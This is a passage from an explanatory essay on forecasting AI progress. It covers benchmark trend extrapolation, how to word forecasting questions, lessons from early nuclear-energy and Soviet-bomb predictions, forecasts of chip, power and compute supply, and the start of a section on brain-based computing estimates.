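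By spring 2026 the order had reversed on some questions, with superforecasters expecting earlier dates than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. For artificial general intelligence, the median dates were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did, by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale compared with 0.20. Their habit of updating on new results may have helped them catch up, but we won't know until at least 2028 whether their earlier dates are better.

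Extending the trend in a straight line is a simpler alternative to asking either group. When LEAP panellists first forecast FrontierMath, the best score had risen from nothing to 19% in just under a year. A straight line through those points reaches about 33% at the end of 2025 and a little over 70% at the end of 2027. The median expert forecast 31% and 55% for those dates, in effect predicting a slowdown. Some experts explicitly argued that the fastest progress was over. Epoch AI found something similar for the cybersecurity tasks, where people who made low forecasts had tended to cite the tasks' difficulty instead of extending the trend.

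Extending a straight line on an ordinary chart can give a forecast that is too low when growth is exponential. If a quantity starts at h₀ and multiplies by g every year, it reaches h₀ × gᵗ after t years. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, but in ordinary units each step is bigger than the last. For example, a time horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles three times reaches 12 hours. Someone who sees the first doubling add 1.5 hours and expects two more increases of that size will forecast 6 hours.

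Todd blames some early mistakes on failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This rule doesn't work for higher scores, because no score can pass 100%, but forecasters can use the odds, p/(1 − p), instead. If the odds keep doubling, a score of 2% takes three doublings to reach 14%, and three more to reach 57%. An AI that fails almost all of a test may therefore be only a few doublings from passing most of it. Even the odds method would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. If the odds had grown in the first eight and a half months of 2026 as they did over the previous eight and a half, the score would have reached about 65%, well short of the actual 94%. Either progress sped up or correcting the problems made the test easier to pass, and probably both happened.

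Choosing the trend is also a judgement. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP panellists began answering in April 2026. If those rates apply to the 80% horizon, it would reach 3.2 hours by the end of December with threefold growth, and 7.5 hours with tenfold growth. The panellists' median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours look like extrapolations of the old trend, whether or not the panellists thought of them that way. Todd forecast six hours.

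Good forecasters who use trends can be wrong too. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, describes an example in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In January, Cotra forecast that AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case progress had sped up. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra then guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

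By then the measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical method that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A trend is least reliable when AI will soon be able to do nearly all of the test's tasks, which is often when people most want to extend it. For a question like the Millennium problems, there is no series of scores to extend, because the answer was no every year until it was yes.

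### Wording the two questions

A feasibility question should leave out the date. For mathematics, it might read: "Could a company with ample money and computing power build a system that proves theorems of this kind, using methods that exist now or that you can foresee? What is the hardest obstacle, and what result would convince you that it had been overcome?" The part about a convincing result matters most, because it gives the forecaster something to watch for. These questions should go to people who have worked on the methods and to mathematicians who know what the problems demand. If they answer that no method exists, the forecaster can ask how long earlier methods in the field took to produce results.

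A timing question needs a date, a threshold and a way to settle it. An example is "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, an AI system will, without mathematical help from people, produce a proof of a named problem that the proof-checking program Lean accepts?" This question asks about the date of the proof rather than the date a prize is awarded, and it specifies how much help is allowed. A question about a test score should also name the version of the test. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two versions of its measure, the second with a larger set of tasks.

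Respondents should see past results on a logarithmic or odds scale, along with recent figures for spending and computing. It helps to ask them for both the probability by a given year and the year when the probability reaches 50%, then show them any conflict between their answers. Ranges need checking too. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the outcome. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have fallen inside more than half of them.

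Superforecasters and other generalists, as well as AI researchers, can forecast when a capability will arrive. Researchers can add most by saying whether they expect the trend to hold, and why. For instance, *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing spending. A generalist could easily miss that argument, but anyone with the spending figures can check it.

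## What nuclear physicists predicted, and where they were wrong

Most forecasts about AI can't be scored yet, but we know how the early forecasts about atomic energy turned out. People asked physicists whether anyone could release the energy in atoms, how big a bomb would have to be, how soon the Soviet Union could build one, and how cheap nuclear electricity would be. The forecasts went wrong mainly because nobody had yet made a crucial discovery, forecasters misjudged how much industrial effort a project would need or get, and they knew too little about costs and politics.

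### Before fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a fuller version from the New York Times, in which he was describing what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report that ran in New Zealand two days after the speech, includes the moonshine remark without that qualification. People often cite the remark as a great scientist's blunder.

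Rutherford was right about the methods available at the time. Two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. Since each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". It was eventually solved by a chain reaction, which produces its own projectiles.

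The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction soon after Rutherford's speech, but the date is uncertain because he told the story in two versions, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, which have no electric charge. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

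Szilard tried to make the idea work with beryllium and later with indium, but neither element would do. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process that physicists named fission. Szilard reinstated the patent five weeks after withdrawing it.

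Almost everyone was surprised, according to Badash and colleagues, because in four decades of experiments physicists had seen nuclei lose only small pieces. Both optimists and pessimists were therefore arguing about how far known processes could improve. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected success, but only after people had travelled to the moon.

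The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave a better answer in 1934, as a colleague later recalled. Landau said that getting nuclear energy with charged particles looked like fantasy, but that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them. He gave no date, and nobody could have supplied a good one, but he identified the discovery to watch for. Physicists changed their minds quickly once that discovery came. Luis Alvarez remembered J. Robert Oppenheimer "proving" that fission was impossible, seeing the evidence a few hours later, and soon talking about bombs.

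### From fission to a bomb

A chain reaction was now possible only if fission released neutrons. Szilard thought this very likely and wanted physicists to keep the matter secret. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He then said there was a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon.

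Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about what caution meant. Fermi thought it meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Knowing more about neutrons could improve the 10% estimate, but it couldn't settle how to act on a 10% chance of disaster.

Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April 1939 he concluded that a bomb was out of the question, because separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". The United States later spent two billion dollars on the bomb and separated uranium on an industrial scale. Bohr was right that the effort would be enormous, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make it. Whether a country would do so depended more on governments and the coming war than on physics.

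Within a year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had made the job look much smaller by calculating the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). Frisch had earlier dismissed the idea of a chain reaction because uranium deposits still existed.

Their calculation starts with the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

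λ = 1/(nσ)

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which made λ 2.6 cm. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm. A uranium sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The main cause was a guess at the cross-section, which nobody had measured for fast neutrons in uranium-235. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so doubling the assumed cross-section cuts the mass to an eighth. Historians of the calculation disagree about how bad the guess was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm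 critical radius* (2026) describes it as twenty times the fission cross-section known in 1940, while *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that it was not unreasonable at the time. Frisch and Peierls also ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei. Bouncing keeps neutrons in the metal longer and lowers the mass needed, so this error partly offset the other.

Their main conclusion still held, because an aircraft can carry a bomb with 46 kilograms of uranium almost as easily as one with 600 grams. Earlier estimates of the uranium needed had run to tons, and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 had warned that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. The memorandum revived British research that had almost been abandoned, and it encouraged the Americans too.

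Despite the error, the calculation was good enough to show that a bomb was possible, but it was useless for planning the factory. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the kilogram they suggested for a bomb would take 10 days, but 46 kilograms would take 15 months.

### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

After Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could work, American officials wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to make one. The table shows some of the estimates reported in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs, and the other people named worked on it as physicists.

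| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952–55, with normal peacetime effort |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if done in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly as late as 1970 |
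| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of these dates. President Truman had thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else on the list, but his estimates were among the worst. He thought little of Soviet engineers and knew that the war had wrecked Soviet industry. Unlike most forecasters, he also knew that an organisation he ran secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin judges Groves more favourably than the accuracy of his dates would suggest. The shortages of uranium and industrial capacity were real, and they slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Stalin could force the whole economy to serve the project, however much civilians suffered,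 and could seize factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Soviet spies had also obtained a good deal of information about the American bomb. Groves seems to have left this out of his estimates, even though he knew more about the spying than other forecasters did.

The physicists who predicted that the Soviet Union would take five or six years to build an atomic bomb had met their Soviet colleagues and rightly thought them capable. They were also somewhat lucky, because they gave less weight to the industrial obstacles that Stalin then overcame by force.

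The CIA's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers too, and they had evidence that could have corrected their forecast. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments to the Soviet Union of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced 3–5 tons a year. Thirty tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts saw these figures but trusted prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviets didn't have the ore. In 1948 they raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* therefore predicts more bombs, but it still gives mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. The CIA repeated that date five days before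 the Soviet test.

Experts on Soviet politics might not have helped. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that many Kremlinologists in 1948 expected the bomb in five to ten years. It credits the Air Force with getting the date right, but Gordin points out that the Air Force had a motive for predicting an early Soviet bomb, because it would be delivering America's own nuclear weapons. The most useful facts, about Soviet ore and Stalin's priorities, were in Moscow. The Americans could still have made better use of the information they had by asking people who understood chemical supplies and espionage to challenge the geological estimate.

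Many forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years passed, much as AI forecasters have tended to say "20 years". They also often didn't say whether they meant a working reactor, a test explosion or a stockpile of bombs.

### Cheap electricity and fusion

Physicists were soon promising cheap power as well. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes Oppenheimer telling a radio audience in 1945 that reactors should generate profitable electricity "in the near future". That September, Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, said that atomic power stations could be working within ten years, according to The Spectator's *Atomic Power in Industry*. His timing was close, since Britain opened the Calder Hall nuclear power station in 1956, but that didn't mean the power would be cheap.

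Some people foresaw that nuclear power would be expensive. Szilard thought in January 1939 that it would cost too much, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department biography. Sir John Anderson, chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Committee, expected that nuclear energy would take many years to become competitive except in specialised uses, according to *Atomic Energy*, a December 1945 newspaper report of his speech. Makhijani quotes General Electric's research director, who warned in 1951 that nuclear power was "expensive power, not cheap power".

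Lewis Strauss, an investment banker rather than a physicist, made the most famous wrong forecast in 1954, when he chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. He said the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". According to *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the president of one electricity company called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $2 of a $10 bill, free fuel still leaves $8 for the power station, the wires and the staff. Electricity companies knew these other costs, which physicists could not work out from the energy in a gram of uranium.

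Knowing today's costs doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast either. Krymm's *A New Look at Nuclear Power Costs* describes forecasts from 1973 that nuclear power would supply as much as a third of the world's energy by 2000. They were based on cost estimates and actual contracts, and oil prices quadrupled within a year, which should have helped nuclear power. But its share in 2000 was less than a tenth. Construction costs had risen sharply, electricity companies had needed fewer new power stations than they expected, and in the United States they had cancelled more than 100 reactors by 1983.

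Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, posed a different forecasting problem. Physicists knew it powered the sun, and in 1934 Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford achieved it in a laboratory, though they used more energy than they got out. Forecasting fusion power required knowing whether experiments were getting closer to a net gain. When Strauss revealed the secret American fusion programme in 1955, he said there had been no breakthroughs and called fusion power a "very" long-range prospect. No power station runs on fusion today, so his caution was justified, but his forecast was hard to get wrong because he gave no date.

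### What carries over to AI

This history is an unreliable guide to how often physicists are wrong. People remember "moonshine" and "too cheap to meter" because the errors are striking, and they forget Anderson's sensible remarks. Scientists also argued both sides of the question for four decades, so some were bound to look right in hindsight. Few stated a probability, as Fermi did with his 10%, so we can't calculate anyone's Brier score or assess their calibration.

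Some of the statements may not have been honest forecasts. According to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy because he feared what it would do in a war. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence, but Badash and colleagues can't tell whether this was a real hunch or idle talk. Groves could not tell Congress about the uranium monopoly that made him confident.

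Gordin is one of the few writers to compare this history with forecasts of artificial general intelligence. He thinks the Soviet bomb was easier to forecast, because the Americans were predicting one country's progress towards a technology they had already built. He sees two of the same problems in AI forecasting: companies keep relevant information secret, and forecasters often don't say exactly what they are predicting.

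The missing discovery is the part of the nuclear case that applies least directly to AI. Before 1939 physicists had no series of results showing steady progress towards usable energy, whereas AI forecasters can track test scores, prices and computing power. Where no such trend exists, naming the result that would change the outlook, as Landau did, is more useful than predicting a date.

Bohr's mistake is easier to repeat. If an AI researcher says a system is impractical because it would need a hundred times more computing power, the forecaster should accept the hundredfold estimate but ask someone else whether a company or government would pay for it. AI forecasters have better evidence on this than Bohr did, because companies are already buying huge numbers of chips, while in April 1939 nobody had spent much on uranium.

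An engineer at a leading AI company could repeat Groves's mistake when estimating how soon a foreign rival will catch up. The engineer knows how hard the work was, but may know little about the rival's chips, spies or political backing. The rival also has the advantage of knowing that the work can be done, as the Soviets did after Hiroshima. With AI, there may be no single event like the Soviet test of August 1949 to show who was right, so forecasters have to agree beforehand on what would count as catching up.

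## Forecasting the supply of chips, power and computing

A forecaster estimating how much compute AI companies will have in two years can look at half-built data centres, chip factories' expansion plans and the queue for grid connections. Industry analysts and electricity planners follow these for a living, and few of them do research on AI.

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs an AI chip, and a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints it on a round wafer of silicon. TSMC then packages the chip with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip working. A cloud company installs the packaged chips in a data centre and finds electricity to run them. The scarcest input limits the supply of computing. The two million H100 chips that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of wafer, but packaging and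 memory were in short supply.

Most of the lead times in the table come from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study of what might limit the growth of AI training.

| Input | Who sees it first | How fast it can expand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and their largest customers | more than two years between Nvidia's last two main generations |
| Fabrication | TSMC and the makers of its equipment | several years for a new factory |
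| Packaging | TSMC and its customers | 30% to 100% a year recently |
| Memory | SK Hynix and its rivals | in 2024, nearly sold out until 2026 |
| Data centres | builders, planning offices, anyone with satellite images | under two years for the largest sites |
| Electricity | utilities and grid operators | under two years for a gas or solar plant, about five for a grid connection, about ten for a transmission line |
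| Money | finance departments and lenders | can change within a quarter |

Export controls or a war over Taiwan could upset any of these schedules, but predicting those takes political knowledge.

Long lead times make the near-term supply of computing fairly easy to forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks construction through satellite images and permits, and in June 2026 it listed the expected size and opening date of dozens of building stages. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, to become the world's largest in July, and by early November it was. The last date on the list was April 2028, 22 months ahead, about as long as the biggest sites take to build. An analyst asked about 2030 has to extrapolate like everyone else. Forecasters of AI progress have nothing comparable to inspect, because the training method that matters most in two years may not exist yet.

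Even the present supply of chips is uncertain. Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news stories, and most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, companies had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimated that only about 16 million H100s' worth was running.

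### The semiconductor roadmaps

Chipmakers have published long-range forecasts for decades. SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, drew up the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) lists national roadmaps from 1992, 1994 and 1997, after which Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the effort. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) describes a worldwide consensus process for forecasting 15 years ahead. Experts set targets for each year and marked the ones that nobody yet knew how to reach.

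Chip forecasts were most accurate about how fast features would shrink. An early roadmap predicted that the smallest features would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007. *Looking to the Future*, which compares early targets with the chips of 2016, judges that these predictions were, if anything, too slow. They are hard to check because manufacturers changed what the labels meant. The "5-nanometre" chips of 2020 had wires that repeated every 36 nanometres, which made them 18-nanometre chips by the roadmap's definition (EDACafe, 2020). A forecast of 5-nanometre chips by 2020 could therefore have been right or wrong depending on its wording.

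Forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, were much worse. The 2001 edition projected growth of 41% a year and the 2013 edition 4%. Over ten years, the first rate would make chips 31 times as fast and the second 1.5 times as fast. Engineers had long known that heat would become a problem, but they couldn't tell whether anyone would find a way round it. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* dates the sharpest revision to 2007, after three editions that had forecast faster growth.

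The early roadmap allowed for 400-millimetre wafers, which would have spread the cost of processing over more chips, but factories were still using 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. Members of a panel described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* thought economics would decide whether the industry ever moved to 450-millimetre wafers. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength, reached volume production in the late 2010s, about a decade late. Some forecasters instead underestimated existing technology, including one who in 1977 predicted the end of ordinary optical lithography, which chipmakers were still using more than 35 years later.

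The choice of experts may have caused some of the errors. A researcher complains in Semiconductor Digest that edition after edition set impossible targets for the insulation between a chip's wires, and that the engineers who wrote them included almost no chemists or materials scientists. This is one person's complaint, but a consensus could plausibly go wrong when it leaves out the relevant specialists.

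The roadmap's successes came partly from coordination. Intel couldn't shrink its transistors until other companies had developed the materials and machines, and those companies needed to know when anyone would buy them. A shared date let everybody prepare for the same year. Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) describes how Gordon Moore's prediction of regular doublings became a self-fulfilling prophecy. A roadmap can work this way only if effort will solve the problem and somebody will pay for it. Setting a date couldn't make fast chips run cool or get manufacturers to buy equipment for bigger wafers. A good record on coordinated targets is therefore weak evidence that the same engineers can predict things they don't control.

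### Extending a cost trend

A forecaster can also predict costs without knowing anything about how an industry works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Earlier forecasters usually fitted a line through past costs and treated each shock as temporary. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher cost.

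The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average change over the past m years. It can go wrong because of future shocks, which add K² to the variance of the error each year, or K²τ in all. The estimate of the average change is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which multiplies that variance by τ². If the shocks are independent, the total is:

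Var(error) = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. In longer forecasts, not knowing the true trend is the larger source.

Suppose a fixed amount of computing costs $100 today, its price has fallen by an average of 30% a year for ten years, and K is 0.15.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-in-three chance |
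|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $60–82 |
| 5 | $17 | $11–25 |
| 10 | $2.80 | $1.40–5.50 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates using only earlier data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicts, provided the model allows for shocks in neighbouring years tending to push in the same direction. They don't want to replace experts, but they point out that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

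Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, is only a weak check on forecasts that extrapolate costs over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A cost model also leaves out how much people will spend. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that computing per dollar doubles every two years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If computing per dollar stayed on its earlier trend, spending on chips would have grown about 1.8-fold a year, which forecasters found hard to predict.

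### Recent forecasts and what happened

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the median forecasts that XPT participants made in 2022 for the cost of the largest AI training run. A similar Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, had resolved at $178 million by October 2024. The last two rows of the table apply growth forecasts from TSMC (50% a year for AI servers) and the chip designer AMD (70% a year for data-centre chips) to Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024.

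| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest run by end of 2024, XPT superforecasters | $35 million | at least $178 million | 5.1 |
| Costliest run by end of 2024, XPT experts | $60 million | at least $178 million | 3.0 |
| Costliest run, Metaculus users | $128 million | $178 million | 1.4 |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue, year to January 2025, at TSMC's rate | $71 billion | $115 billion | 1.6 |
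| Nvidia data-centre revenue, year to January 2025, at AMD's rate | $81 billion | $115 billion | 1.4 |

All five forecasts were too low. The Nvidia comparison is rough, because TSMC and AMD were forecasting a whole market over several years. But Nvidia dominated that market, and its data-centre business earned another $131 billion in the next three quarters, according to Epoch AI.

Most XPT forecasters knew that some analysts expected training costs to rise steeply, but rejected the idea. One team wrote that the cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure". Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold spending down. Instead, companies bought far more computing as it got cheaper. The forecasts for later years look even worse. At the top of their implied ranges, spending on the largest training run would grow by 11% a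 year for superforecasters and 19.5% for experts. At those rates, starting from each group's 2024 median, the cost would reach $490 million in about 2050 for superforecasters and in 2036 for experts. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, cost about that much to train.

Few of those experts specialised in chips or corporate budgets. About a third came from fields other than AI or general catastrophic risk, and outsiders didn't yet know what OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. The experts had also started with higher figures and lowered them during the discussions. Ajeya Cotra acknowledged the same gap in expertise in a 2020 forecast of AI timelines. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra called the hardware-price estimates the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and said she had neither read the industry's detailed forecasts nor interviewed any hardware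 experts.

Epoch AI's 2024 study drew on much more of this specialist evidence. It concluded that by 2030 companies could probably carry out training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, and that power would probably be the first limit. The study based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which had needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computing, but chips would be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double that efficiency, and training would last three times as long. Together, these three changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

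The study projected that single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would be possible by 2030. An Amazon site in Indiana used by Anthropic has already reached about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt site would open in early 2028. The study deliberately assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected. Those forecasts largely left out what companies might do to avoid waiting for grid power. For example, xAI ran its data centre mainly on mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4.

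The estimates for chips were closer. The study expected production of AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside each package, to grow by 30% to 100% a year. If the average die became 20% to 50% more powerful each year, the 2.5-fold growth in computing power implies about 70% to 110% more dies a year, near the top of the range or just above it. The growth of the largest sites was also a mild surprise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the doubling time for the performance of leading AI supercomputers at nine months, but the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record grows 11-fold in two years instead of sixfold.

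The largest known training run, by contrast, has fallen behind the study's trend of fourfold growth a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, the trend implied about 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4 matched that almost exactly. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though the trend by then implied about five times as much compute. Companies may have trained bigger models without saying so. They also use their compute for other things. The study assumed that a lab could devote about 80% of its compute to training new models, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 went to the final runs for released models, and much of the rest to experiments. The analysts seem to have underestimated the supply of compute and perhaps overestimated how much of it a company would put into one model.

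In late 2025 the LEAP panel forecast the worldwide capacity in 2030 of hyperscale data centres (at least 100 megawatts). The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 92 gigawatts from experts, 86 from superforecasters and 83 from the public, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency had projected 62 to 108, and all three medians are near the middle of that range. If the panellists started from the agency's figures, the survey adds little to them.

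The experts' median forecast of 92 gigawatts implies growth of about 17% a year. That looks low, although nobody can score it until 2030. AI computing alone drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, and OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The building boom would probably have to slow soon for the forecast to be right.

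Money is the input to AI computing most likely to change without much warning. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few boards could quickly cut total investment. In June 2026, those companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on savings and lenders. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts continued growth but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not continue. Chip and power specialists can say what companies are able to build, but whether investors will keep funding it is a question for financial analysts. The XPT forecasts are a reason not to assume that investors will stop.

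### What more compute buys

A supply analyst could correctly predict that a company will have ten times as much compute in 2028 without knowing how good its AI will be. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements, which an analyst couldn't have learned from satellite images of its data centre.

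The same chips can also become more useful. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and knowing how many chips TSMC can package doesn't narrow that range.

It is better to ask supply analysts a question they can answer, such as how many H100-equivalents will be running in American data centres at the end of 2027, and what could delay them. The forecaster can then give AI researchers that number and ask what they would expect to achieve with that much computing power, and how much of it their employers would let them use for training.

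## Using what is known about brains and minds

Supply analysts can forecast how much computing power a company will have in 2028, but not how much an AI would need to match a person. The human brain offers one way to estimate that, because it already does what people hope general AI will do. Cognitive scientists, who study how people perceive, learn and reason, also have views on what AI still lacks and how to test for it.

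### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many operations a second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, talked to more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method asks what it would take to imitate the brain's workings closely enough to do the same tasks. For example, if a brain has 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, each passes on one signal a second, and imitating a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
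- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that.
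- The communication method compares how fast information moves around brains and computers. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

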